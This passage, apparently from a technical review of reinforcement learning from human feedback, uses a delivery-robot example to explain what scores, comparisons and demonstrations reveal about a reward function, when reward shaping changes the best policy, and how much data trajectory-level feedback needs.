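If a user chooses one trip over another 73% of the time, for example, the first trip's return is higher by 1. Comparing every trip with one reference trip then determines all the returns up to an additive constant, the reference trip's unknown return. Adding the same amount to every return doesn't change which policy is best, so Lang and colleagues conclude that such comparisons determine the optimal policy. They state this for users who observe everything the agent does, and show that it can fail for users who see only part of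 it.

Only one constant remains unknown if the user compares trips from different starting points. If the user compares each trip only with others from the same depot, a separate constant remains unknown for each depot. Comparisons between language-model answers usually have the same limitation, because people compare answers to the same request. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025), the corresponding shift in the reward can differ for every context. It cancels when a person compares two answers in the same context, so their choices provide no information about it.

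With unlimited repetitions, the frequency of "good" labels can in principle reveal as much as exact scores, though a single label reveals very little. Suppose again that the weighted features of a trip add up to its return. In the logistic model of Chatterji and colleagues, the return is then the logarithm of the odds of a "good" label, so a trip labeled "good" 95% of the time has a return of about 3. The additive constant is also known, because a trip with a return of zero is labeled "good" exactly half the time.

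Comparing fragments removes the remaining ambiguity in the reward, because potentials cancel only over complete trajectories. The proof by Skalse and colleagues compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, so the probability of choosing the step determines its reward. A user would choose the turn into the quiet street over the empty fragment 88% of the time under the original delivery rewards, but 5% of the time under the shaped rewards.

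The result for fragments depends on a very flexible set of comparisons, including comparisons with an empty clip, which real interfaces rarely offer. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both returns equally, so no comparison can detect it. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what remains undetermined when fragments have a minimum or maximum length. Their result therefore describes the most that noisy comparisons could reveal, and experiments with fixed-length clips reveal less.

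### What a perfect ranking reveals

A delivery user who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the four trips. If a door is worth the same on either street, that order shows that the front door is worth more than the back door, and that the street matters more than the door, because the user prefers the quiet street with the back door to the busy street with the front door. The bonus for a quiet street could still be 1.01 or 2,000 times the bonus for the front door.

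Without the assumption about doors, the feedback determines even less about the reward. Any four returns in decreasing order fit the feedback. For example, if the returns are 100, 99, 98 and 0, the front door is worth 1 after the quiet street and 98 after the busy one.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes how to learn a reward from noiseless preferences by solving a linear program, which finds the best solution to a set of linear conditions. Each comparison adds the condition that the preferred trajectory has the higher return. For the delivery robot, such a program can find a reward that ranks the trips correctly, but many other rewards satisfy the same conditions, and which one the program returns depends on the objective the designer chose.

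Rankings can reveal much more when trajectories reuse the same steps in different combinations. Suppose the user compares whole days of two deliveries, each rewarded in the same way. On the first day, both deliveries go to back doors, one by a quiet street and one by a busy street. On the second, both go to front doors by busy streets. Both days have a return of 2, so the user is indifferent, which shows that a quiet street is worth exactly two front doors. If the street bonus were 20, the user would clearly prefer the first day.

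*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if two reward functions rank every conceivable trajectory the same way, and the discount rate γ is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by scale and an additive constant. Conceivable trajectories include every infinite sequence of states and actions, even those the environment doesn't allow. The result fails if the ranking covers only possible trajectories. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where paths branch and never rejoin and all reward stops at the end. In that environment, the returns can change in any way that keeps their order. The delivery robot's environment is such a tree, which is why its user's feedback reveals so little about the reward.

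Skalse and Abate consider the result for all conceivable trajectories more relevant, because a reward that depends on the tree shape requires detailed knowledge of the environment and would not produce the same behaviour in a different one. That is a good reason to prefer it when studying what rewards can express. But a user giving feedback usually judges what the agent has actually done, so the weaker result for possible trajectories seems safer to rely on when learning from feedback.

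How much noiseless comparisons of fragments reveal about the reward also varies widely between environments. Comparing each step with an empty fragment shows whether its reward is positive, negative or zero. In some environments, the user reveals only these signs and the steps' ranking by reward. In others, one action is worth exactly as much as another done twice, and that tie determines everything about the reward except its scale.

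A designer can learn the relative magnitudes of rewards from a user who makes no mistakes by asking them to choose between lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The user prefers the lottery with the higher expected return. Suppose the delivery user can have the quiet street with the back door for certain, or a gamble with an 80% chance of the best trip and a 20% chance of the worst. If the street bonus is 2, the certain trip is worth 2 and the gamble 2.4, so they gamble. If the street bonus is 20, the certain trip is worth 20 and the gamble 16.8, so they don't. The designer can vary the odds until the user is indifferent, then calculate the ratio between the two bonuses. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the same idea in the 1940s to derive numerical utilities from choices between gambles. The scale of the reward remains unknown because doubling every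 reward doubles the value of both options.

### Why mistakes are informative

A noisy user can reveal more than a perfect one because, in the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward between the options grows. For example, two users might both value the front door at 1, while one gives the quiet street a bonus of 2 and the other gives it a bonus of 20. If they never made mistakes, they would give identical answers about the four trips. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can distinguish them by how often they make mistakes. The first picks the busy street with the front door over the quiet street with the back door 27% of the time, and the second does so about once in 180 million choices.

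The example also shows how much the theorem relies on unlimited data. When returns differ greatly, a noisy user almost never makes mistakes, so their feedback is in practice the same as a noiseless user's. A designer would have to wait for those rare mistakes to distinguish a street bonus of 20 from one of 30.

Some kinds of noise don't help distinguish the two users. Suppose both instead pick the worse trip one time in ten, however much worse it is. Their answers are noisy, but each answer is equally likely from either user, because the error rate no longer depends on the difference in returns. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the precise structure of the noise.

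Those results also assume that the designer knows how careful the user is. In a more general model, a constant β multiplies the difference in returns, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. From the choices, the designer can then infer only the product of β and that difference. A careful user with small rewards and a careless user with large ones can make the same choices. Not knowing β therefore leaves only the scale of the reward unknown, as with lotteries, and doesn't change the best policy.

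### When the noise takes another form

If the designer assumes the wrong curve relating differences in return to choice probabilities, the inferred sizes of those differences will be wrong. Under the logistic curve, the delivery user's choices of 73%, 88% and 95% correspond to differences of 1, 2 and 3. Under the normal curve, which is also commonly assumed, they correspond to about 0.62, 1.18 and 1.67, so the largest difference is about 2.7 times the smallest instead of three times.

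The error can show up in the data, however. The best and worst trips are three places apart in the ranking, and the user chooses the better of two neighbouring trips 73% of the time. Under the normal curve, that rate implies a difference of about 0.62 between neighbours, so the best and worst trips should differ by 1.85. But the user's choices between those two trips imply a difference of 1.67. The logistic curve has no such mismatch.

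Kallus uses this kind of consistency to show that choices can determine the reward, up to scale and a shift for each context, even when the curve is unknown. The same curve must apply to all comparisons, and the comparisons must cover a rich enough range of differences. In the delivery example, four trips happen to be enough. The user is equally consistent about every pair of neighbours, so under any increasing curve the trips are equally spaced, which means the street matters exactly twice as much as the door. If the spacing were uneven, four trips would usually give only a range for this ratio.

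So the logistic form is more than the designer needs, but some common rule across comparisons is essential. Xing (2026) examines what happens without one in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. A person may choose almost at random because two options are about equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model interprets both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing's model instead gives the log-odds of a choice as

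η + βΔ

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention they pay to this pair, and η is a bias such as a habit of picking the first option. If attention is the same for all pairs and there is no bias, the learned reward is correct except for its scale.

If attention varies, even the inferred order can be wrong. In one of Xing's examples, options A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. The person picks A over B and A over C only about 60% of the time each, because those differences are hard to see, but picks B over C about 88% of the time. The person picks the better option more often in every pair, but with unlimited data and equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks B above A. The strong preference for B over C raises B's estimated value well above C's, while the weak preference for A over C keeps A's estimate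 closer to C's.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain that such a fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the person's actual choice probabilities, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. The result therefore depends on how often the designer shows each pair. In Xing's example, A would rank first again if the designer showed B against C less than about half as often as each of the other pairs, even though the person's judgements would be the same.

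Economists have long known a more general version of this problem. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) note in *Time Will Tell* that one can infer nothing about preferences from choices without some assumption about the noise. Even an option that a person chooses most of the time may not be the one they prefer on average. Suppose a delivery user favours the front door by 1 point on three days out of four, but on the fourth needs the back door and favours it by 5. They choose the front door 75% of the time, yet the back door is better on average by half a point. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can sometimes identify which option is better on average, because people tend to decide faster when the difference is large.

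Designers can partly check their assumption against the data. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds around any cycle of comparisons must add up to zero. For example, if the log-odds of preferring the best delivery trip to the second-best are 1, and those of preferring the second-best to the worst are 2, then those of preferring the worst to the best must be −3. Xing applied this test to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots, and found sums further from zero than chance would explain, so no single reward can reproduce those votes exactly under this model.

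Passing the test proves less than failing it, because biased choices can also pass. If people favour a familiar format by a fixed amount, the log-odds still add up to zero around every cycle, and the fitted reward includes that preference for the format. Xing also proves that if biases can take any value, every possible reward fits the same choice probabilities equally well.

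## When does the missing information change what the agent should do?

Potential shaping can make a reward function look nothing like the user's without changing the agent's best behaviour. After shaping with a potential Φ, the Q-value of each action becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the gaps between actions stay the same. In the shaped delivery rewards, the doors at the end of the quiet street earn 6 and 5 instead of 1 and 0, but the front door is still better by 1. Skalse and colleagues show that the average return of every policy shifts by the same amount, so shaping preserves the order of all policies, including which one is best.

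If an agent stays in the environment where the user judged it, exact scores or Bradley–Terry comparisons of full trajectories are enough to find the best policy. They can fall short if the user never makes mistakes while outcomes depend on chance, if the user sees only short clips, or if the discount factor or the environment changes.

### Risky actions

A perfect ranking of trips is enough for the delivery robot because nothing in its world is random, so it can take the trip at the top. An agent whose actions have random outcomes also has to know how much better one outcome is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds. Winning the gamble is worth 11 in one version of the task and 9 in the other, and losing is worth −10 in both. In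 both versions, a user who never makes mistakes ranks winning above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above losing. But the gamble is worth 0.5 on average in the first version and −0.5 in the second, so the agent should take it only in the first. The agent can't learn which version it is in from these comparisons, however many it sees.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agent could tell the two versions apart by how often the user makes mistakes, but only after a very large number of comparisons. The user would choose the safe outcome over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning earns 11, and about once in 8,000 if it earns 9.

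Knox and colleagues also simulated the problem in small grid worlds, using ten grids for each set of stakes and 3,000 comparisons per grid. A safe exit gave a reward of 50, and risky exits gave one of two rewards with equal probability. When those rewards were 1,000 and −50, the risky exits averaged 475, so the agent should have chosen them. The standard method, which assumes that people compare summed rewards, found a near-optimal policy in none of the ten grids, whether or not the answers contained Bradley–Terry noise. This is probably because even a noisy user almost never makes a mistake when the stakes are this high. When the risky rewards were 100 and −1,000, the method failed in all ten grids with noiseless answers but succeeded in all ten with noisy ones. Why noise helped only in the second case is less clear. The method succeeded with the other two sets of stakes, but in one of them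 the risky exits averaged 49.5, so the choice between them and the safe exit hardly mattered.

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off. They don't know which request will come next, so they have to weigh better answers to some requests against worse answers to others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples while training a model on plain comparisons. The overall loss fell, but for 27% of the examples it ended higher than it began. The model got worse on some requests as it improved on others, and the training data didn't show how much each request mattered.

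### Runs of different lengths

Many tasks end when the agent succeeds or fails, so some runs last longer than others. In such tasks, even a noisy user's answers may not determine the best policy, because comparisons of equal-length clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step.

Such a constant can change which policy is best. Suppose the delivery robot can circle the block before delivering, and the user's reward for each lap is −1. If the learned reward adds 2 to every step, each lap earns 1, and the robot does best by circling forever. In a task that never ends, or that always ends after the same number of steps, the constant is harmless because it affects every run equally.

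This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' proof that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step, because they allow fragments of different lengths. Adding c to every step changes the gap between a two-step fragment and a five-step one by 3c, which the user's choices would reveal. Comparisons of complete runs with different lengths reveal c for the same reason. Skalse and colleagues also treat a finished run as one that stays forever in a final state with zero reward, which rules out adding a constant to every step. The constant remains unknown when designers cut all clips to the same length and never show what happens after a run ends.

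Knox and colleagues therefore include some clips in which the run ends early, and set the reward for all the remaining steps to zero. They tested this on comparisons made by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The clips showed a simulated delivery vehicle that received a reward of 50 for reaching its destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for most moves. Policies were scored on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the best policy gets 1. Without the early-ending clips, the standard method's policy scored −12.7. With those clips, the standard method found near-optimal policies even when the data was split into ten parts and each part was used separately. A method that assumes people judge the quality of decisions instead of summed rewards scored 0.999 without the early-ending clips.

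The remedy itself assumes that the user places no value on the time after a run ends. Knox and colleagues point out that this may be wrong if finishing frees the agent for other useful work. A delivery company with a queue of parcels would want its robot to finish quickly even if the driving cost nothing.

Other designers avoid the problem by making every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues did this for another reason. An episode that ends when a robot falls over reveals information about the task that the human judge never supplied, so they replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixed lengths remain common partly because the standard method does so badly without them. They also note that rescaling the learned rewards to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, sets the constant without evidence that the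 user would agree with it.

### Single steps and the discount factor

Rankings of very short clips can also fail to show how rewards add up over time. Suppose a robot can take a one-step shortcut with a reward of −10, or a two-step detour. Each detour step has a reward of −4 in one version of the task and −6 in another. A user who ranks single steps without mistakes prefers either detour step to the shortcut in both versions. But the whole detour totals −8 in the first version and −12 in the second, so the robot should take it only in the first. Knox and colleagues prove that this can happen with clips of any fixed length, because there is always a possible task with a longer detour.

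One-step clips also contain no information about the discount factor γ, even if the user's choices are noisy. The return of a single step is its reward, because discounting starts at the second step. Suppose an agent can collect 3 now or 5 two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 4.05 and the agent should wait, but with γ = 0.7, it is worth 2.45 and the agent should take the 3. A user who compares single steps gives the same answers for either γ. If the user compared three-step clips, one with the 3 at the start and one with the 5 at the end, their choice would depend on γ. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the designer knows γ.

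Knox and colleagues observe that in the best-known applications, developers fine-tune language models using segments of length one, where a whole answer counts as one step. If training also treats each answer as a complete task, there are no later rewards to discount, so γ has no effect. It starts to matter when developers use the learned reward to plan a longer conversation.

A discount factor can also lead the agent to the wrong choice after it learns from feedback on full trajectories. Knox and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning often needs a lower γ than the task's true one. But potentials cancel only if planning uses the same γ as the feedback. Under the shaped delivery rewards, taking the quiet street and then the front door earns −3 + 6γ, while taking the busy street and then the front door earns γ. The robot correctly chooses the quiet street when γ = 1, but it chooses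 the busy one when γ is below 0.6. Under the user's own rewards, the quiet street is better by 2 for any γ.

### A new environment

Suppose customers start collecting their parcels at the end of the street, so the robot's trip ends there. The user still values the quiet street at 2 and the busy one at 0. The shaped reward gives −3 for the quiet street and 0 for the busy one, so a robot that plans with it takes the busy street. The shaped reward fitted every score for the old trips perfectly because the reward at the doors made up for the −3, but the new trips don't reach the doors.

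*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that, in general, shaping can change the best policy unless the potential is zero wherever runs end. In the new delivery task, the learned reward makes the agent choose the wrong street whenever the potential is more than 2 higher at the end of the busy street than at the end of the quiet one. The step rewards that regression and RUDDER produced earlier would still favour the quiet street, but the feedback did not guarantee this.

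If runs still end in the same places, shaping preserves the best policy even when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues show that transfer can fail for a different reason when the reward depends on the state an action leads to. Suppose the quiet street is clear half the time and blocked by roadworks otherwise, and the user's reward is 2 for a clear street and 0 for a blocked one, so choosing the street is worth 1 on average. A reward of −21 for a clear street and 23 for a blocked one has the same average. If the street is later clear three quarters of the time, the average becomes 1.5 under the user's reward but −10 under the alternative.

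Their theorem covers any such change. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the transition probabilities in the training and deployment environments, R₁ the user's reward function, and L(s, a) any set of numbers at all. Then there is a reward function R₂ for which

- under τ₁, every action has the same average reward as it does with R₁;
- under τ₂, the average reward is exactly L(s, a) for every action whose transition probabilities changed.

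The proof solves two linear equations for each such action, one for its average in each environment. The equations always have a solution if the two probability distributions differ, however slightly. If the quiet street were clear 51% of the time instead of 50%, the alternative rewards would still exist but would need to be more extreme.

The theorem applies to any feedback that depends only on the average reward of each action. Demonstrations are the main example, because an expert chooses an action before knowing how it will turn out. Someone who judges whole trips, however, sees whether the street was clear, so exact scores or noisy comparisons that cover both outcomes are enough to find the best policy when only the odds change. The risk with this kind of feedback is in transitions that never occurred in training. If the quiet street had always been clear, the user's scores would contain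 no information about roadworks, and the learned reward for a blocked street could be any number.

Designers can avoid the theorem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on how the action turns out. Skalse and colleagues warn that this assumption may not fit the user, who might well care whether the street was blocked. The assumption also doesn't remove potential shaping. Suppose a diversion now leads from the quiet street to the doors at the end of the busy one. Under the user's rewards, the quiet street followed by the front door earns 2 + 1 = 3, and the busy street followed by the front door earns 1. Under the shaped rewards, these routes earn −3 + 1 = −2 and 1, so the robot takes the busy street.

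*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies how rewards of this restricted form, learned from demonstrations, transfer to new environments. A reward learned in one environment transfers only if that environment reveals enough about the parts of the reward that matter in the new one. Demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

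### Choosing what to deploy

A designer may have to act before collecting more feedback. Under the all-or-nothing test of Skalse and colleagues, the feedback is insufficient if even one reward in the feasible set leads to a slightly different policy. Lazzati and Metelli instead measure how much the designer could lose. For a policy, the loss is the gap between its average return and the best possible average return. Because the loss depends on the unknown true reward, the designer chooses the option whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli call that loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for the intended use. If it is small enough, the designer can go ahead without knowing the true reward.

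In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, two rewards fit the feedback. Under the first, action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0. Under the second, A is worth slightly less than 1, say 0.9, and B is worth 1. The best action depends on which reward is correct, but always choosing A never loses more than 0.1. The best mixture chooses B about 9% of the time and never loses more than about 0.09 on average. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that an even mixture would be better than always choosing A, but it would lose 0.5 on average under the first reward.

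The calculation needs limits on the rewards, because unlimited potentials would allow unlimited losses. For the delivery trips that now end at the street, suppose the designers know the four original scores and that every step reward lies between −3 and 3. The quiet street could then be worth from 0 to 3, and the busy street from −2 to 3. Always choosing the quiet street could lose up to 3, and always choosing the busy one up to 5. Choosing the quiet street five times out of eight limits the average loss to 1.875. If the designers also knew that no step has a negative reward, always choosing the quiet street would lose nothing. The busy street with the back door scored 0, so the busy street would have to be worth exactly 0, and the quiet street would be worth at least 0.

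Lazzati and Metelli tested the approach in a small simulation of a road with three kinds of item along it. They used six pieces of feedback to estimate how much a simulated person preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference in return was 0.39, but rewards that fit the feedback gave differences anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, finds the two ends of this range and returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fit the feedback could have given an error of up to 1.64. The range also includes zero, which shows that the feedback hadn't established which way of steering the person preferred.

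Choosing an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback, as most methods do, can be much worse when the goal is a policy. Suppose the feedback shows only that a certain policy is optimal. A reward of zero for every step fits this feedback because it makes every policy optimal, including the one that is worst under the true reward. A designer can reduce the worst-case loss to zero by choosing a reward under which the known policy is the only optimal one.

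Sometimes the best reward to deploy doesn't fit the feedback at all. Suppose a robot can leave a parcel at the front door, at the back door or with a neighbour, and two rewards fit the feedback:

| Delivery | If the user wants the front door | If the user wants the back door |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | 1 | 0 |
| Back door | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbour | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training the robot on either reward risks a loss of 1. Leaving the parcel with the neighbour never loses more than 0.5, but it isn't the best choice under either reward or any weighted average of the two. To make the robot reliably choose the neighbour, the designer has to give it a reward that the feedback has ruled out as a description of the user. Lazzati and Metelli note that earlier work had looked for rewards only inside the feasible set. Their example shows that the best reward for limiting a user's worst-case loss can differ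 from the one that best describes the user.

Guarding against the worst case can also be too cautious if the worst case is unlikely. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati, 2025) proposes planning with the average of the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. Lazzati developed the method for demonstrations, but the idea also applies to the delivery scores. With step rewards between −3 and 3, the average value is 1.5 for the quiet street and 0.5 for the busy one, so the robot would always take the quiet street. It would do better than the cautious mixture if the user prefers quiet streets, but it could lose 3 instead of 1.875 if they don't.

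## How much more data does trajectory-level feedback need?

Real users judge a limited number of trajectories, so it matters how quickly an agent learns from them. Theorists usually measure this by how many trajectories an algorithm needs before its policy's average return is within ε of the best. They study how that number grows with the horizon H, the number of steps in a trajectory.

An upper bound gives a number of trajectories that is enough for some algorithm, and a lower bound gives a number that every algorithm needs on at least one problem. If a bound is of order H⁴/ε², doubling the task length H multiplies the number by 16, and halving the acceptable error ε multiplies it by 4. Both kinds of bound usually leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so a designer can't calculate from the order alone how many trajectories to collect.

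### Coverage

An agent can explore by choosing its own runs, or it can learn from a fixed dataset that another policy produced. Learning from a fixed dataset depends heavily on coverage, which is whether the data include what a good policy would do. The usual measure, C, is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the good policy takes an action in a given state to how often the data contain that action in that state. Trajectory coverage is the largest such ratio over whole trajectories, and it is never smaller than C.

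Trajectory coverage can be far larger than C. Suppose a robot delivers ten parcels, choosing the front or back door for each, and its state records only which parcel comes next. If the robot picked each door by coin flip when the data were collected, the correct door appears half the time for every parcel, so C = 2. The full sequence of correct doors appears on average once in 1,024 runs, so trajectory coverage is 1,024. With 40 parcels, C is still 2, but trajectory coverage is over a trillion.

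### Learning from a fixed dataset

A user who judges only whole trajectories might seem to need data with good trajectory coverage. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that ordinary coverage is enough if the score is the exact sum of the step rewards. Their method splits the data in two, fits a step reward to the scores in one half, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and then runs any algorithm designed for step-level feedback. With returns between 0 and 1, fitting the reward adds an error of order

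H^(3/2) · √(C · log|R| / n)

where n is the number of trajectories and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. This takes of order H³C/ε² trajectories. The data must cover every policy that the algorithm might choose. A pessimistic version, which assumes the worst where data are thin, needs only coverage of the best policy.

The learned reward could be badly wrong at single steps while its errors cancel over the trajectories in the data, and a new policy might combine the steps so that the errors no longer cancel. Jia and colleagues show that this problem is limited at states that appear often in the data. Many beginnings lead to such a state and many endings follow it, and the data mix them freely because the policy that collected the data chooses actions based only on the current state. If the error on the beginnings varied much, the error on whole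 trajectories would vary too, and the regression would have penalized it. So the error before the state must be roughly the same however the agent got there, and the error after it must be roughly the negative of that number. This is potential shaping again, which doesn't harm the choice of policy. A new policy reaches rarely visited states at most C times as often as they appear in the data, which limits the effect of errors there.

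Jia and colleagues conclude from this that any practical advantage of step-level feedback probably comes from the limits of current algorithms, since the statistical difficulty is the same "up to polynomial factors in horizon". But those factors are not small, since H³ is a million for a task of 100 steps.

The result also offers little when each state records everything that came before. This is true of a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, if its state is the text so far. No two beginnings lead to the same state, so C is as large as trajectory coverage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models. The delivery robot with one parcel has the same problem on a small scale, because its streets never rejoin. Under coin-flip data, C and trajectory coverage are both 4.

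Designers who can restart a task from the middle can also run a policy from each intermediate step and turn the outcomes into step rewards. Jia and colleagues prove that if the step rewards are the advantages of any policy, the best policy for those rewards is also best for the original task. Q-values can fail as step rewards because they count later rewards repeatedly. Suppose one action earns 3 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and 2 at the next step. With Q-values as rewards, the first action still earns 3 in total, but the second earns 2 immediately and 2 again at the next step, so the agent picks the worse action. Advantages avoid this because, like RUDDER's step rewards, they count each change in expected return once.

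### The cost of one noisy score

How much of this cost can a better algorithm avoid? Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, answer with an algorithm and a lower bound for scores that may be noisy. The algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), starts with a policy that acts at random and then repeats two steps:

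1. Choose a step reward r and a set of Q-values f together, so as to minimise the sum of three terms: how much better f rates the current policy's actions than the actions in the data; β times the inconsistency between f and r; and β times the squared error between the summed r and the scores.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(f/η) and rescale, so that actions with high Q-values become more likely.

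After K rounds, OPAC picks one of its K policies at random and follows it for the whole run. The two terms with β keep r close to the scores and f close to the values that r implies. Among pairs of r and f that fit about equally well, the remaining term favours the one that makes the current policy look worst. This pessimism keeps the algorithm from choosing actions that look good only because the data barely cover them.

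With step rewards between 0 and 1, OPAC's error is on the order of H²√(C/n), where C concerns only the best policy, so it needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories to reach error ε. The scores must be right on average and lie between 0 and H, and the candidate rewards must include the true one. The candidate Q-values must also include the result of one step of planning with any candidate reward, a condition called completeness. This assumption is demanding because adding candidates can break it.

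Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general. Their hard example is a chain of H steps with two actions each, like the robot with many parcels. The right action earns (1 + Δ)/2 and the wrong one earns (1 − Δ)/2, and each action in the data was chosen by a coin flip. The user scores each trajectory either H or 0, and the probability of H is the return divided by H. One wrong action lowers the chance of a score of H by only Δ/H, which is 0.2 percentage points with 50 steps and Δ = 0.1.

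Earlier work had established a lower bound of order H³/ε² for step-level feedback, so Ren and Xie estimate that scoring only whole trajectories requires H times as many trajectories, or gives √H times the error for the same number. The gap is wider in their own example. With one score per run, detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points takes roughly 250,000 runs. If the user instead gave each step its own noisy label, "good" 55% of the time for the right action and 45% for the wrong one, roughly 100 runs would be enough. Here, whole-trajectory scores require H² times as many trajectories, or give H times the error for the same number.

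Trajectory-level feedback needs more data partly because it compresses H rewards into one label, but much of the increase comes from how noisy that label is. If the user of the 50-step chain reported each return exactly, about 50 varied runs would give enough equations to find the better action at every step. If each step added its own independent noise to the score, the data requirement would be of order H³/ε². The H⁴ requirement therefore applies to crude verdicts on long runs, and careful numerical scores should require much less data.

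The upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors, one of which is the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. In the hard example, this factor grows in proportion to H, so the bounds may be further apart than "up to logarithmic factors" suggests.

### When the user compares

To learn from comparisons, OPAC needs only a different fitting loss. Ren and Xie report that the dependence on H and C stays the same "up to preference-model constants". But those constants depend on H. In their version of the Bradley–Terry model, a number γ multiplies the difference between returns, and the guaranteed number of trajectories grows by a factor of about 1 + 1/α, where

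α = (γ²/2) · e^(γH) / (1 + e^(γH))²

For γ = 1, this factor is about 44,000 when H = 10 and almost a billion when H = 20. It is so large because users almost never make a mistake when returns differ greatly, which is also why a street bonus of 20 was so hard to measure. Jia and colleagues find a similar exponential factor and attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model rather than to their proof.

This is a worst case, because the calculation treats every pair as if its returns were as far apart as possible. Data with many close pairs should need far fewer comparisons. The factor also grows much more slowly, in proportion to H², if γ shrinks in proportion to 1/H, as it would for a user who judges a difference relative to the length of the run. The theorems take γ as given, so they don't show whether people judge this way.

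### All-or-nothing tasks

The bounds so far assume that a trajectory's return is the sum of its per-step rewards. Some tasks, such as writing a proof or opening a combination lock, succeed only if every step is right. Ren and Xie show that learning such tasks can take exponentially many trajectories, even when the data cover every action well.

Suppose the user of the robot with H parcels says "good" only if every parcel reached the right door. Under coin-flip data, a run succeeds with probability 1/2^H, and each failed run rules out only one sequence of doors. The best policy always succeeds, but Ren and Xie prove that, in the worst case, any learner with at most 2^(H−2) trajectories has a success rate at least 1/8 below the best policy's, on average.

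| | H = 10 | H = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per success in the data | 1,024 | 1.1 trillion |
| Trajectories that still leave a loss of at least 1/8 | 256 | 275 billion |
| Coverage C | 2 | 2 |

If the user correctly labeled each door, a single run would be enough, because if one door is wrong, the other is right. If the user instead reported only the number of right doors in each run, about 40 varied runs would be enough for H = 40. The need for exponentially many runs therefore comes from the all-or-nothing rule combined with the lack of step labels.

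It also comes from the quality of the data. In the proof, the required number grows with trajectory coverage, and choosing doors by coin flip makes that as bad as possible. If the data came from a policy that chose the right door 90% of the time, about one run in 68 would complete all 40 deliveries, so all-or-nothing feedback is much more useful for improving a competent agent than for training one from scratch.

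Ren and Xie also look for outcome rules between sums and all-or-nothing that remain learnable. The designer must know the rule, and it must work backwards one step at a time, as sums and products do. The number of trajectories then grows only polynomially with H as long as two coefficients stay small. One of them, κ, is the largest value over pairs of candidate rewards of

(total squared difference in step rewards) / (squared difference in outcomes)

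with both averaged over the data. A large κ means that very different step rewards lead to almost the same outcomes. In the parcel example it is at least H · 2^(H−1), or about 5,000 for ten parcels. The other coefficient, χ, measures how much of the difference in step rewards survives when the algorithm plans.

A small κ is sufficient but not necessary for OPAC to find a good policy. When returns are ordinary sums of rewards, two reward functions that differ by potential shaping can give identical returns, which makes κ infinite, yet OPAC still finds a good policy.

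### Learning by exploring

An agent that explores can fill gaps in its data, but it loses reward through the mistakes it makes while learning. The early theory measured this loss as regret, the total reward an algorithm loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. For feedback that gives the exact or noisy sum of a trajectory's rewards, Efroni and colleagues proved a regret bound on the order of SAH√K when the agent knows the transition probabilities, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Du and colleagues later reduced the bound to SA√(HK) by planning the first episodes to cover the state–action pairs well.

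According to Du and colleagues, the algorithms of Chatterji and colleagues for good/bad labels either take too much computation to run or have regret of order K^(2/3). With regret of that order, cutting the average loss per episode to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many for regret of order √K.

Bounds that grow with the number of states are useless for an agent that sees camera images. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces that number with coverability, C_cov. C_cov is the value of C that the best possible dataset would achieve for all policies at once, so it depends on the environment and not on any particular dataset. The paper's algorithm is optimistic, unlike OPAC, which is pessimistic. In each round it jointly chooses a step reward and Q-values that fit the scores so far and predict a high return.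 It then runs H episodes, following the new policy for one step in the first, two steps in the second, and so on, and finishing each episode with a fixed reference policy.

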